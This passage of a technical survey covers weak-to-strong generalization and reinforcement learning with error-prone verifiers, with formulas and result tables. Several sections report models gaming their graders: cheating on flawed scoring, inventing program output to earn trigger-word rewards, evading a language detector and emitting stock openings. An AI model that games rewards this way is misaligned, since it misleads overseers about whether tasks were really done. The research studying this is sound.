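These results compare a student with its supervisor at a single amount of data. In *Improved Scaling Laws via Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Ridge Regression*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) study how fast each model's error falls as the data grows. Both models pass inputs through fixed random features and learn only how to weight the results, with a penalty on large weights. The supervisor learns from n labels, each the true value plus a random error. The student learns from new inputs labelled only by the supervisor.

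They assume that the kth strongest pattern in the data has strength k^(−α), with α above 1, and that the true rule depends less and less on the weaker patterns, at a speed set by a constant r. The best rate at which any method can guarantee to reduce its squared error is then

n^(−2αr/(1 + 2αr)).

For example, if α is 2 and r is ½, the error falls as n^(−2/3), so ten times as many labels cut it by more than three quarters.

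A supervisor trained with too small a penalty fits the random errors in its own labels, and in the worst case its prediction error does not fall as n grows. Wu and colleagues found that a student trained only on this supervisor's labels can still reach the best possible rate, provided r is at most 1. The supervisor's errors are mostly spread across many weak patterns. A student with a suitable penalty, or with few enough features, can't fit these weak patterns, so it learns the strong ones, which the supervisor got roughly right.

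So the result covers errors that began as random noise and reached the student through a badly tuned supervisor. These are closer to the errors in the theory of random errors than to those of Yudkowsky's raters, who share a misconception. The supervisor isn't weak in the usual sense, since it fits more of the weak patterns than the student does. With an optimally tuned supervisor, no student's error can fall faster than the supervisor's own.

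The student can sometimes also reduce a supervisor's bias, the systematic error that remains even when the supervisor's training labels contain no noise. It can do this only if it has more features than the supervisor and r is above ½. With an unlimited supply of weak labels, the student can cancel only the noise and cannot reduce the bias.

In the formula, n is the number of labels the supervisor itself had. When the supervisor's error does not fall, the student needs roughly n weak labels to reach the best rate, but adding more while n stays fixed does not bring the student's error to zero. The rates come from an approximate formula for the student's error. Wu and colleagues' proof that this approximation is accurate enough covers only part of the range they study, though it closely matched their simulations.

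### 75, 2,000 and 20,000 weak labels

*From Linear to Nonlinear* (Oh, Song and Yun, 2025) varies the number of weak labels while keeping the supervisor the same. Each artificial input combines random noise with patterns that indicate its class. Of the inputs, 40% contain only easy patterns, 30% only hard ones and 30% both. The supervisor is a linear model, which can't learn the hard patterns because they appear with opposite signs within the same class. It can only guess on the hard-only inputs, so it gets at least 15% of all inputs wrong. After training on 5,000 correct labels, it was right 85.1% of the time, almost as good as a linear model can be.

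The student is a small neural network that can learn both kinds of pattern. Its training data includes correct labels for the hard patterns, mostly on inputs that also contain an easy pattern. About three quarters of all inputs with a hard pattern have correct labels.

| Weak labels | What happened to the student |
|---|---|
| 75 | Fitted every label and was about as accurate as the supervisor |
| 2,000 | Fitted the labels and became more accurate than the supervisor |
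| 20,000 | Became almost perfect early in training, then got worse as it went on to fit the wrong labels |

With 75 labels, the student sees too few hard patterns to learn them and fits the labels mainly by memorising the noise in each input, so the overfitting is harmful. With 2,000, it still memorises noise but also learns the hard patterns, so the overfitting is benign. Oh and colleagues prove how much data this change requires, up to a constant factor. For linear models, *Provable Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Benign Overfitting* (2024) also proves that weak-to-strong training has distinct phases.

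With 20,000 labels, the student learns the patterns faster than it memorises the wrong labels. At its best, it agreed with only about 85% of its training labels, because it disagreed with the supervisor wherever the supervisor was wrong. But once the student predicts the correct labels confidently, they have almost no effect on its weights, while each wrong label still has its full effect. As training continues, the wrong labels can outweigh the correct ones, and the student begins to lose the hard patterns. Its accuracy often ends up close to the supervisor's or below it. Oh and colleagues prove the early success but not the later decline, which they observed in simulations.

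They looked for the same pattern in pairs of handwritten digits, after dimming some digits to make them hard and adding noise around the edges. The table shows averages over five runs, each with 300 passes over the data.

| Weak labels | Supervisor's accuracy | Student's accuracy | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 86.1% | 84.6% | −1.4 |
| 1,000 | 85.9% | 88.3% | +2.4 |
| 1,500 | 86.4% | 88.5% | +2.0 |
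| 2,000 | 86.7% | 87.4% | +0.8 |
| 2,500 | 85.9% | 86.6% | +0.7 |

The gain rises and then shrinks, as the theory suggests. But the students' accuracy varied by 1 to 4 points from run to run, so the later decline could be chance. The simulations are stronger evidence, and they agree with the fall in accuracy that Burns and colleagues saw within a single pass over the training data. More weak labels help a student learn the correct answers but also the supervisor's mistakes, so the choice of when to stop training matters more.

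### Biases that survive refinement

*Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization* (Somerstep, Ritov and colleagues, 2025) proves that when the supervisor is biased, two standard methods leave some errors even with unlimited data and careful training. The first is training the student directly on the weak labels, possibly mixed with data from the student before fine-tuning. The second is label refinement, in which the student reads some of the supervisor's labelled examples and then writes new labels.

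One analysis treats a language model as a mixture of concepts, such as personas, and assumes that fine-tuning should change only how often the model uses each one. The supervisor demonstrates the right concept imperfectly. For example, it may answer politely, as it should, but get many facts wrong. A student trained directly on these answers learns both the politeness and the false facts. With refinement, the student infers from the examples that it should be polite, then writes new answers using its own facts. But the examples rarely rule out the other personas completely, so some of the new answers still come from the wrong one. With either method, the error tends to a value above zero as the number of labels grows.

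Somerstep and colleagues also describe a procedure that does converge to the right answer. It estimates the concepts in the strong model's data and in the supervisor's labels separately, matches them up, and uses the strong model's version of each. The procedure relies on outside knowledge, so it is consistent with the argument that labels alone can't reveal patterned errors. It assumes that the supervisor's version of each concept resembles the right one more than any other, and that the data is enough to tell the concepts apart. The researchers call the procedure idealised and possibly impractical for tasks such as mathematical reasoning.

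In a small test, GPT-4o-mini was trained to adopt a persona using answers from four weaker models. Direct training made its answers less accurate. Refinement preserved accuracy but transferred the persona only partly. A simple version of the matching procedure, which grouped the strong model's answers into clusters and trained on the cluster closest to the weak answers, did well on both accuracy and persona transfer. A persona is a favourable case because it is fairly easy to separate from the content of an answer.

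### Choosing a supervisor

*Accuracy Is Not Value* (Li and Cai, 2026) shows that the most accurate supervisor is not always the best teacher, because a student inherits only the errors it can represent. In one of the paper's examples, the supervisors have the same average squared error of 5 in two situations that differ only in where the largest part of that error lies. The student's error is 3 when that part lies outside what the student can represent and 6 when it lies inside.

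Another of their examples shows why more unlabelled inputs don't help to choose. Three coin tosses, u, z and v, describe each input, and each toss is worth +1 or −1. The supervisor answers 2u + z + v, and the student can use only u and z, so it learns 2u + z.

| True answer | Supervisor's squared error | Student's squared error |
|---|---|---|
| u/2 + v | 3.25 | 4.25 |
| −u/2 − v | 11.25 | 8.25 |

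In the first row, the student loses the supervisor's correct information about v, and in the second it drops the supervisor's mistake about v. The supervisor's labels and the student's predictions are the same in both rows, so nobody can tell from them whether training the student helped.

A few clean labels can be enough to choose between supervisors. Li and Cai prove that the number needed depends at most on how many supervisors there are, not on how many features the student has. Their results apply to squared error and to students whose predictions are linear in the labels, such as a linear layer on top of a frozen network, but not to fine-tuning a whole language model.

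Clean labels can also help select which of a supervisor's answers to use. Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi (2026), in *Trust Functions*, trained a small network to predict from a supervisor's internal activity whether its answer is correct. They trained the network on one set of multiple-choice questions with known answers, applied it to five other sets, and kept only the labels it rated most likely to be correct. With Qwen3-0.6B as the supervisor, 98% of the kept labels were correct, although that model answered only 52.6% of the test questions correctly. The table compares students trained on equal numbers of labels.

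| Supervisor (accuracy) | Student | No training | Random weak labels | Trusted weak labels | Correct labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo2-1B (43.1%) | OLMo2-7B | 65.1% | 69.3% | 73.7% | 73.8% |
| OLMo2-1B (43.1%) | OLMo2-13B | 73.8% | 74.7% | 80.9% | 81.2% |
| Qwen3-0.6B (52.6%) | Qwen3-4B | 72.0% | 78.5% | 80.0% | 80.6% |
| Qwen3-0.6B (52.6%) | Qwen3-14B | 79.4% | 86.0% | 87.1% | 87.0% |

Students trained on trusted labels did nearly as well as students trained on correct ones. The students were already far more accurate than their supervisors before any training, so this is an easier test than recovering the gap that Burns and colleagues measured. On hard mathematics problems, only 69% of the trusted labels were correct, and training on them beat training on random weak labels by just 0.6 to 2.4 points. The filter also requires correct labels from a related task, and it became less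 reliable when the task format changed, such as from multiple-choice questions to chess puzzles.

In one experiment, labels from a weaker model worked better than labels from a stronger one. Africa and Mani (2026), in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, taught an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to cheat by exploiting flaws in how its tasks were scored. They then trained it on its own answers, which reduced the cheating. When they replaced some of those answers with answers from other Llama models, the result depended heavily on the other model's size.

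| Share of answers replaced | Change in cheating, 8-billion-parameter source | Change in cheating, 70-billion-parameter source |
|---|---|---|
| None | −19.5% | −24.9% |
| 25% | −27.8% | −11.7% |
| 50% | −39.0% | −2.4% |

These must be relative changes, since the model cheated only 22.8% of the time to begin with. Nothing had been replaced in either case in the first row, so the 5.4-point difference between its two figures gives some idea of the variation between runs. The trends are much larger than that. Africa and Mani suggest that answers from a model of similar size may suit the student better, or that the larger model's answers are too uniform. They describe the smaller source model as the instruction-tuned version in one place and the base version in another. The test covers one kind of misbehaviour in one model and measures cheating instead of accuracy, so it doesn't show that less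 accurate labels produce a more accurate student.

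## Reinforcement learning with graders that make mistakes

In reinforcement learning, a model learns from marks on its own answers instead of from labelled examples. Developers use it to train language models in mathematics and programming, where software can compare an answer with an answer key or run code against tests. The program or model that marks the answers is called the verifier. A false positive is a wrong answer that the verifier marks as right, and a false negative is a right answer that it marks as wrong.

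Real verifiers reject some correct answers (false negatives) and accept some wrong ones (false positives). *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviewed 58 studies of verifiers. On MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, a rule-based checker had 10.4% false negatives and no false positives, while a language model acting as verifier had 16.2% false negatives and 33.6% false positives. Rule-based checkers often reject correct answers in an unexpected format, such as "0.5" when the key has "1/2". Tests for code tend to accept wrong programs because they cover only some of the possible inputs.

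### From marks to updates

A popular training method is group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). Each update has four steps:

1. The model writes several answers to the same question. Each answer is called a rollout.
2. The verifier gives each answer a reward of 1 or 0.
3. GRPO subtracts the group's average reward from each reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. The result is the answer's advantage.
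4. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative advantage less likely.

Suppose two of eight answers are right. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each right answer has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong answer has an advantage of −0.58. If the verifier also accepts one wrong answer, the three accepted answers get 1.29 each, so a third of the positive advantage goes to the wrong one. If all eight answers get the same reward, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question.

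### When errors slow learning and when they reverse it

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, worked out what random marking errors do to this process. A right answer earns a reward with probability 1 − FN, where FN is the false-negative rate, and a wrong answer earns one with probability FP, the false-positive rate. The difference is

J = 1 − FN − FP,

which statisticians call Youden's J. It is 1 for a perfect verifier and 0 for one whose marks say nothing about correctness. When both error rates equal η, J is the factor 1 − 2η from the theory of random label errors.

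Let p be the probability that the model answers a question wrongly, and σ the standard deviation of the rewards. The expected advantage of a right answer exceeds that of a wrong one by J/σ, and p changes at the rate

dp/dt = −(J/σ) p²(1 − p)²,

where t is the number of training steps multiplied by the learning rate. Everything on the right except J is positive, so the sign of J decides the direction. If J is positive, the error falls towards zero. If J is negative, it rises towards 100%. The equation also has a limit that no verifier can remove: if the model never answers a question correctly, p stays at 1, because there is no right answer to reward.

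Rad and colleagues tested this by training Qwen2.5-3B, a model with 3 billion parameters, to write Python programs. They used 10,239 problems and groups of eight answers, and ran each setting five times. The model solved about 12.8% of the validation problems before training.

| J | False positives | False negatives | Problems solved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% |
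| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% |
| 0.0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.2% |

The change of direction at J = 0 is clear. The claim that noisy training eventually catches up is less certain, because Rad and colleagues ended their runs after 1,410 steps, when the noisy ones were still behind.

### What "slower" means

Late in training, p is small and (1 − p)² is close to 1, so the equation becomes roughly dp/dt = −(J/σ)p². How p changes from there depends on σ = √(q(1 − q)), where q = 1 − FN − Jp is the probability that an answer earns a reward.

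If there are false negatives, q approaches 1 − FN and σ approaches a constant, σ₀ = √(FN(1 − FN)). Then 1/p grows at the steady rate J/σ₀, which gives

p ≈ σ₀/(Jt).

Without false negatives, q is 1 − Jp, so σ is about √(Jp) and shrinks along with p. The equation becomes dp/dt = −√J p^(3/2). Now 1/√p grows at the steady rate √J/2, which gives

p ≈ 4/(Jt²).

The error therefore falls with the square of training time when the verifier accepts every correct answer, but only in proportion to training time when it rejects some.

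| False positives | False negatives | J | Error at t = 100 | Time to reach an error of 0.0004 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 1.0 | 0.0004 | 100 |
| 30% | 0% | 0.7 | 0.0006 | 120 |
| 10% | 20% | 0.7 | 0.006 | 1,430 |

The last two rows have the same J, but the error at t = 100 is ten times higher with false negatives. No fixed multiple of training time makes up for the false negatives. Reaching an error of 0.0004 takes 14 times as long as with clean marks, and reaching 0.00004 takes 45 times as long. Rad and colleagues write that training at J = 0.5 needs roughly twice as many steps, but that estimate leaves out the effect of the errors on σ.

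The difference comes from dividing by the standard deviation, σ. When only one answer in 100 is wrong and the grader makes no errors, σ is about 0.1 and the wrong answer has an advantage of about −10, so GRPO penalizes rare wrong answers heavily. With 20% false negatives, σ stays near 0.4 however rare wrong answers are, and a wrong answer's expected advantage is only about −1.7.

This contrast is probably smaller in practice, because the equation assumes very large groups. In a group of eight, an advantage can't exceed √7 (about 2.6), so even clean training should slow to the 1/t rate once mistakes become rare.

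In the experiment, runs at J = 0.3 with only false negatives did better than those with only false positives. Rad and colleagues cite this as support for the late-time formulas, but the formulas predict the opposite. They also don't apply to a model that is still wrong most of the time, as this one was before training. Out of 1,000 answers from the untrained model, about 128 would be right. A verifier with 70% false positives would reward all of these and about 610 wrong answers. A verifier with 70% false negatives would reward only about 38 answers, all of them right. At that starting point, the full equation predicts that the model learns about 2.3 times as fast with the false negatives as with the false positives. So false positives do more damage while a model is mostly wrong, but this reverses once it is mostly right.

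Random errors can even leave an error rate that further training does not reduce if training includes a KL penalty, which discourages the model from moving far from its original behaviour. Rad and colleagues show that training then settles where the pull of the rewards balances the penalty, and that this point depends on J. Suppose the original model is right half the time and the reward term has ten times the weight of the penalty. Their equation then gives a final error of about 7% with clean marks, and about 14% with 10% false positives and 20% false negatives.

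### Paying for errors with more answers

Mitsuhashi, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Empirical Compute-Supervision Tradeoffs in RLVR*, tested whether extra compute can make up for a bad verifier. They trained Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems. They did 108 runs for each model size, one for every combination of six false-positive rates (0% to 50%), six false-negative rates (0% to 50%) and three rollout counts (8, 16 or 32 per question).

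More rollouts helped at every error rate, but the noisy runs generally stayed behind clean runs with the same number of rollouts. Mitsuhashi and colleagues conclude that compute can't close the gap and that reducing false negatives is the better investment. For the final accuracy of the larger model, they fitted

accuracy = 0.508 + 0.0344 log₂ r + 0.565f + 0.577n − 0.936f² − 1.052n² − 1.978fn,

where r is the number of rollouts, f the false-positive rate and n the false-negative rate. Each doubling of rollouts adds 3.4 percentage points, so the formula gives a price for errors in doublings. In the corresponding formula for the smaller model, a doubling adds 6.2 points.

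| False positives | False negatives | Change in accuracy, 1.5 billion | Doublings to make up for it | Change in accuracy, 0.5 billion | Doublings to make up for it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0% | +8.5 | none | −6.1 | 1.0 |
| 0% | 30% | +7.8 | none | −2.1 | 0.3 |
| 30% | 30% | −1.4 | 0.4 | −16.6 | 2.7 |
| 40% | 40% | −17.8 | 5.2 | −29.9 | 4.8 |
| 50% | 50% | −42.1 | 12.2 | −47.0 | 7.6 |

The last row shows the limits of the formulas. With 50% errors of both kinds, J is zero and the marks carry no information, so no number of rollouts would help. The formulas also add the same amount per doubling of rollouts at every error rate. This assumes a constant gap, so they can't be used to test whether extra rollouts narrow it.

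In Mitsuhashi and colleagues' formula for the larger model, both kinds of error can raise accuracy. With no false positives, accuracy rises until the false negative rate reaches 27%, for a gain of 7.9 points. The largest gain from false positives alone is 8.5 points. The formula therefore doesn't support their claim that false negatives steadily reduce accuracy while a moderate rate of false positives helps. In the smaller model, false positives do more harm than false negatives, as the equation of Rad and colleagues suggests for a model that is wrong more often.

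The predicted gains may be an artifact of fitting a quadratic curve, which has to bulge upwards if accuracy hardly changes at low error rates and then collapses near 50%. Mitsuhashi and colleagues also warn against relying on the exact optimum, because they ran each combination only once.

Their appendix also weakens the claim about compute. It tests 4 to 64 rollouts, with both kinds of error at equal rates. The larger model did better with 64 rollouts and 30% errors than with 4 rollouts and no errors, and the smaller model did so even with 40% errors. In these cases, sixteen times as many rollouts made up for the errors, although 64 rollouts with a clean verifier would still be better if one were available.

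Rad and colleagues' prediction concerns longer training, so the persistent gaps don't refute it either. Extra rollouts make each update less dependent on chance but don't add updates. Mitsuhashi and colleagues trained for one pass over the data because rewards had levelled off by then. They also used a KL penalty, and the theory predicts that noisy runs with such a penalty will level off at a lower accuracy.

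The larger model lost less to most combinations of errors, which might suggest that size helps, but the evidence from bigger models is inconclusive. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) at first found that the 4-billion-parameter version of Qwen3 did better than the 8-billion-parameter version when 40% of marks were wrong, but the order reversed after they added runs of the 8-billion-parameter version.

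### Errors that change and errors that stay

Plesner and colleagues trained the 8-billion-parameter model on 374 short Python problems and tested it on 90 others. Each time a problem came up in training, the model wrote 16 programs, and the experimenters chose at random, with a fixed probability, whether to invert every test result for all 16. The table shows how much the average test score late in training differed from 89.0, the score when no results were inverted.

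| Chance of inverted results | Change in score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | −0.8 | −4.3 to +2.7 |
| 10% | −0.6 | −3.0 to +1.8 |
| 20% | −0.6 | −2.9 to +1.8 |
| 30% | −2.0 | −4.2 to +0.2 |
| 40% | −8.4 | −13.1 to −3.8 |

At error rates up to 20%, the losses are below one point, but the intervals allow for losses of three points or more. The intervals reflect only differences between training runs tested on the same 90 problems, so the uncertainty about new problems is larger.

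Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, reached a much more pessimistic conclusion. They re-examined the data from *Spurious Rewards*, an earlier study in which models had improved even when trained on supposedly wrong answer keys. These keys were a model's answers that a checker had rejected. Zhu and Kang looked at 20 of them and found that eight were right. They then had GPT-5 Pro list every valid answer to each problem, compared the keys with these lists, and checked samples by hand. They removed 16.4% of the data.

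Training Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the remaining 12,769 problems, all with wrong keys, gave scores 8.5 to 10 points lower than training on clean keys. The model did no better than one rewarded just for putting its answer in the required box. When Zhu and Kang mixed right and wrong keys, the average drop in score grew roughly in proportion to the share of wrong keys, from 1.5 points at 10% to 9.8 points at 100%.

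They found similar losses with human errors. They took 600 questions from BIRD, a dataset for translating questions into database queries, and corrected the 372 (62%) that had errors. Five models with 32 billion to 685 billion parameters scored 5.7 to 12.1 points lower when trained on the original version than on the corrected one.

One important difference between the two studies is how long an error lasts. In the runs of Plesner and colleagues, training visited each problem about 33 times. With a 20% chance of inversion at each visit, the chance that a problem's results were inverted on more than half of its visits is less than one in 10,000. Later correct marks therefore outweigh the wrong ones. A wrong answer key, by contrast, is wrong at every visit, so if 20% of the keys were wrong, 20% of the questions would be graded against a wrong answer throughout training.

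Averaging J over a dataset hides differences between questions. Suppose 10% of the answer keys are wrong and the verifier is otherwise perfect. J for the whole dataset is then close to 0.9, and training should be only a little slower. But on a question with a wrong key, the verifier rejects every right answer, so the false-negative rate is 100% and J is zero or negative.

The damage then depends on which wrong answer is in the key. If none of the model's answers match it, they all get zero and the model learns nothing from the question. But suppose eight of 16 answers are right and four make the same mistake as the key. The four mistaken answers get an advantage of 1.73, and the eight right ones get −0.58. Each time the model trains on this question, it is pushed further towards the mistake. Zhu and Kang's wrong keys came from the model itself, so the model could match them easily. Its average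 reward was 149% higher on the wrong keys than on the right ones.

Errors that persist across visits to a question aren't always worse than errors redrawn at each visit. When Plesner and colleagues inverted the marks at half of all visits, the average score late in training fell to 35.5, below the model's 48.7 before training. Zhu and Kang's model lost only 9.8 points with every answer key wrong. Inverting half the marks at random makes every question uninformative, while making half the keys wrong leaves the other half of the questions intact. A wrong key also rewards only the wrong answers that match it, whereas an inverted mark rewards all wrong answers.

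The two studies differ in the task, the model and how the experimenters chose the wrong marks, as well as in whether the errors persisted. Neither compared fixed and redrawn errors with everything else equal. Neither varied the number of questions either, so they can't show whether adding questions with the same share of wrong keys would reduce the harm. It might if the keys are wrong at random, since similar questions with right keys could outweigh the wrong ones.

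The effect of errors also depends on how they are grouped. An error that inverts all 16 results in a group reverses every comparison between the answers. If this happens at rate η, the advantages on average keep their direction and shrink by the factor 1 − 2η. Errors that affect single answers change only some of the comparisons within a group. Plesner and colleagues found that inverting results for single programs or single tests at a 10% error rate lowered the best scores of two models by 3 to 5 points, but they ran these settings only once or twice.

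They also replaced the tests with language models that predicted whether each program would pass. Training with a 30-billion-parameter verifier reached a best score of 87.1, compared with 90.0 for clean marks. With a 4-billion-parameter verifier, the score peaked at 70.4 and then declined while the verifier's rewards kept rising. Both verifiers recognised more than 90% of correct programs, but the smaller one accepted more wrong ones.

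### Improvement without correct marks

Qwen-2.5-7B also tolerated many wrong rewards in *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit* (Lv, Xie and colleagues, 2025). When the researchers flipped 40% of the rewards in mathematics training, the model still improved from 5% to 72%, compared with 75% with correct rewards. But according to Gupta and Joshi, Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when Lv and colleagues flipped 30%.

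Another of their experiments suggests why Qwen did so well. Lv and colleagues rewarded the model for phrases such as "first, I need to" without checking any answers, and it reached over 70%. These rewards contained no information about which answers were right, so the training must have brought out skills the model already had. *Spurious Rewards* likewise found large gains from entirely random rewards for Qwen2.5-Math models, but not for Llama or OLMo models.

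Some of these gains may also come from memorised test questions. Gupta and Joshi cite a study that gave models the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem. Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed 54.6% of the problems word for word, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. Of the 46 studies in their review that train a model, 44 use Qwen. High scores after noisy training are therefore weak evidence that a model learned from the noisy marks.

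### Correcting the marks

If the error rates are known, training can compensate for them. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, developed two ways to do this. The first replaces each reward r with

(r − FP)/J.

If a grader has 10% false positives and 20% false negatives, the corrected reward is 1.29 for an accepted answer and −0.14 for a rejected one. The average reward is then exactly 1 for right answers and 0 for wrong ones. As J approaches zero, the corrected rewards get larger and vary more, just as corrected labels do in supervised learning. GRPO's normalisation would cancel this rescaling, so the correction has to be applied after it.

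The second method needs only the false-negative rate, which a small language model can estimate by rechecking some of the rejected answers. Gupta and Joshi report that the corrections gained 1.2 to 2.8 points with real verifiers. A similar method, *Noise-corrected GRPO*, improved accuracy by up to 6.7 points on mathematics and 1.5 on code.

These corrections assume that errors depend only on whether an answer is right. Zhu and Kang tried the second method on data where half the answer keys were wrong. They supplied the true error rates, which don't identify the wrong keys, and the method did not reliably improve on ordinary GRPO.

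### Mistakes a model can learn to trigger

A verifier's error rate can change during training because the model's answers change. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* using sums of decimal numbers, which a program can mark perfectly. They added specific flaws to the verifier and trained Qwen3-1.7B and OLMo3-7B. With correct marks, both models improved from about 20% accuracy to about 90%.

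Random errors and consistent false negatives, even extreme ones, mostly delayed learning. When the verifier rejected every answer in English, Qwen learned to answer in Chinese, and OLMo learned to get past the language detector by repeating words. Both models then improved at arithmetic.

Consistent false positives had worse effects. One verifier accepted any answer that contained a chosen word. Gupta and Joshi report final accuracies of 64.3% when the word was "Certainly" and 0.6% when it was "python", compared with 85.6% with clean marks. A model can begin with "Certainly" and still do the sum properly, but the model rewarded for "python" learned to write code that it couldn't run and then invent the output.

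Egashira and colleagues repeated the experiment with many three-token phrases and found that the outcome depended largely on how often the phrase appeared before training and whether answers containing it were better or worse than average. Common phrases caused collapse when they were associated with worse answers and a plateau when they were associated with better ones. Rare phrases associated with worse answers tended to disappear.

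A low error rate at the start did not guarantee good results. In another test, the verifier accepted answers close to the right one, and its false-positive rate rose to nearly 100% by about step 50. J was then close to zero, because the verifier accepted almost every answer, and learning stalled. When the verifier accepted near misses on only one side of the right answer, it made fewer mistakes at first, but the models ended up less accurate.

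A more capable model can suffer more from the same grader flaw because, as Gupta and Joshi note, a model too weak to produce the flaw's trigger can't exploit it. Capacity is not the only factor, though, since Llama-3.1-8B resisted such flaws better than Qwen models of similar size. Real flaws also vary in how easily models find them. In one study Gupta and Joshi review, a language model acting as verifier accepted stock openings as answers, and 94% of the trained model's outputs became "Thought Process:". In another, incomplete tests for short Python programs inflated the training reward by 8.4 points, but accuracy on held-out problems hardly changed and the false positives did not grow over 800 steps.

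Adding some correct marks can help. Egashira and colleagues switched to a perfect verifier at regular intervals. When they used it at one step in ten, training that would have plateaued was only delayed. Preventing collapse required using it at every second step, and even then the models usually kept producing the trigger alongside correct reasoning.
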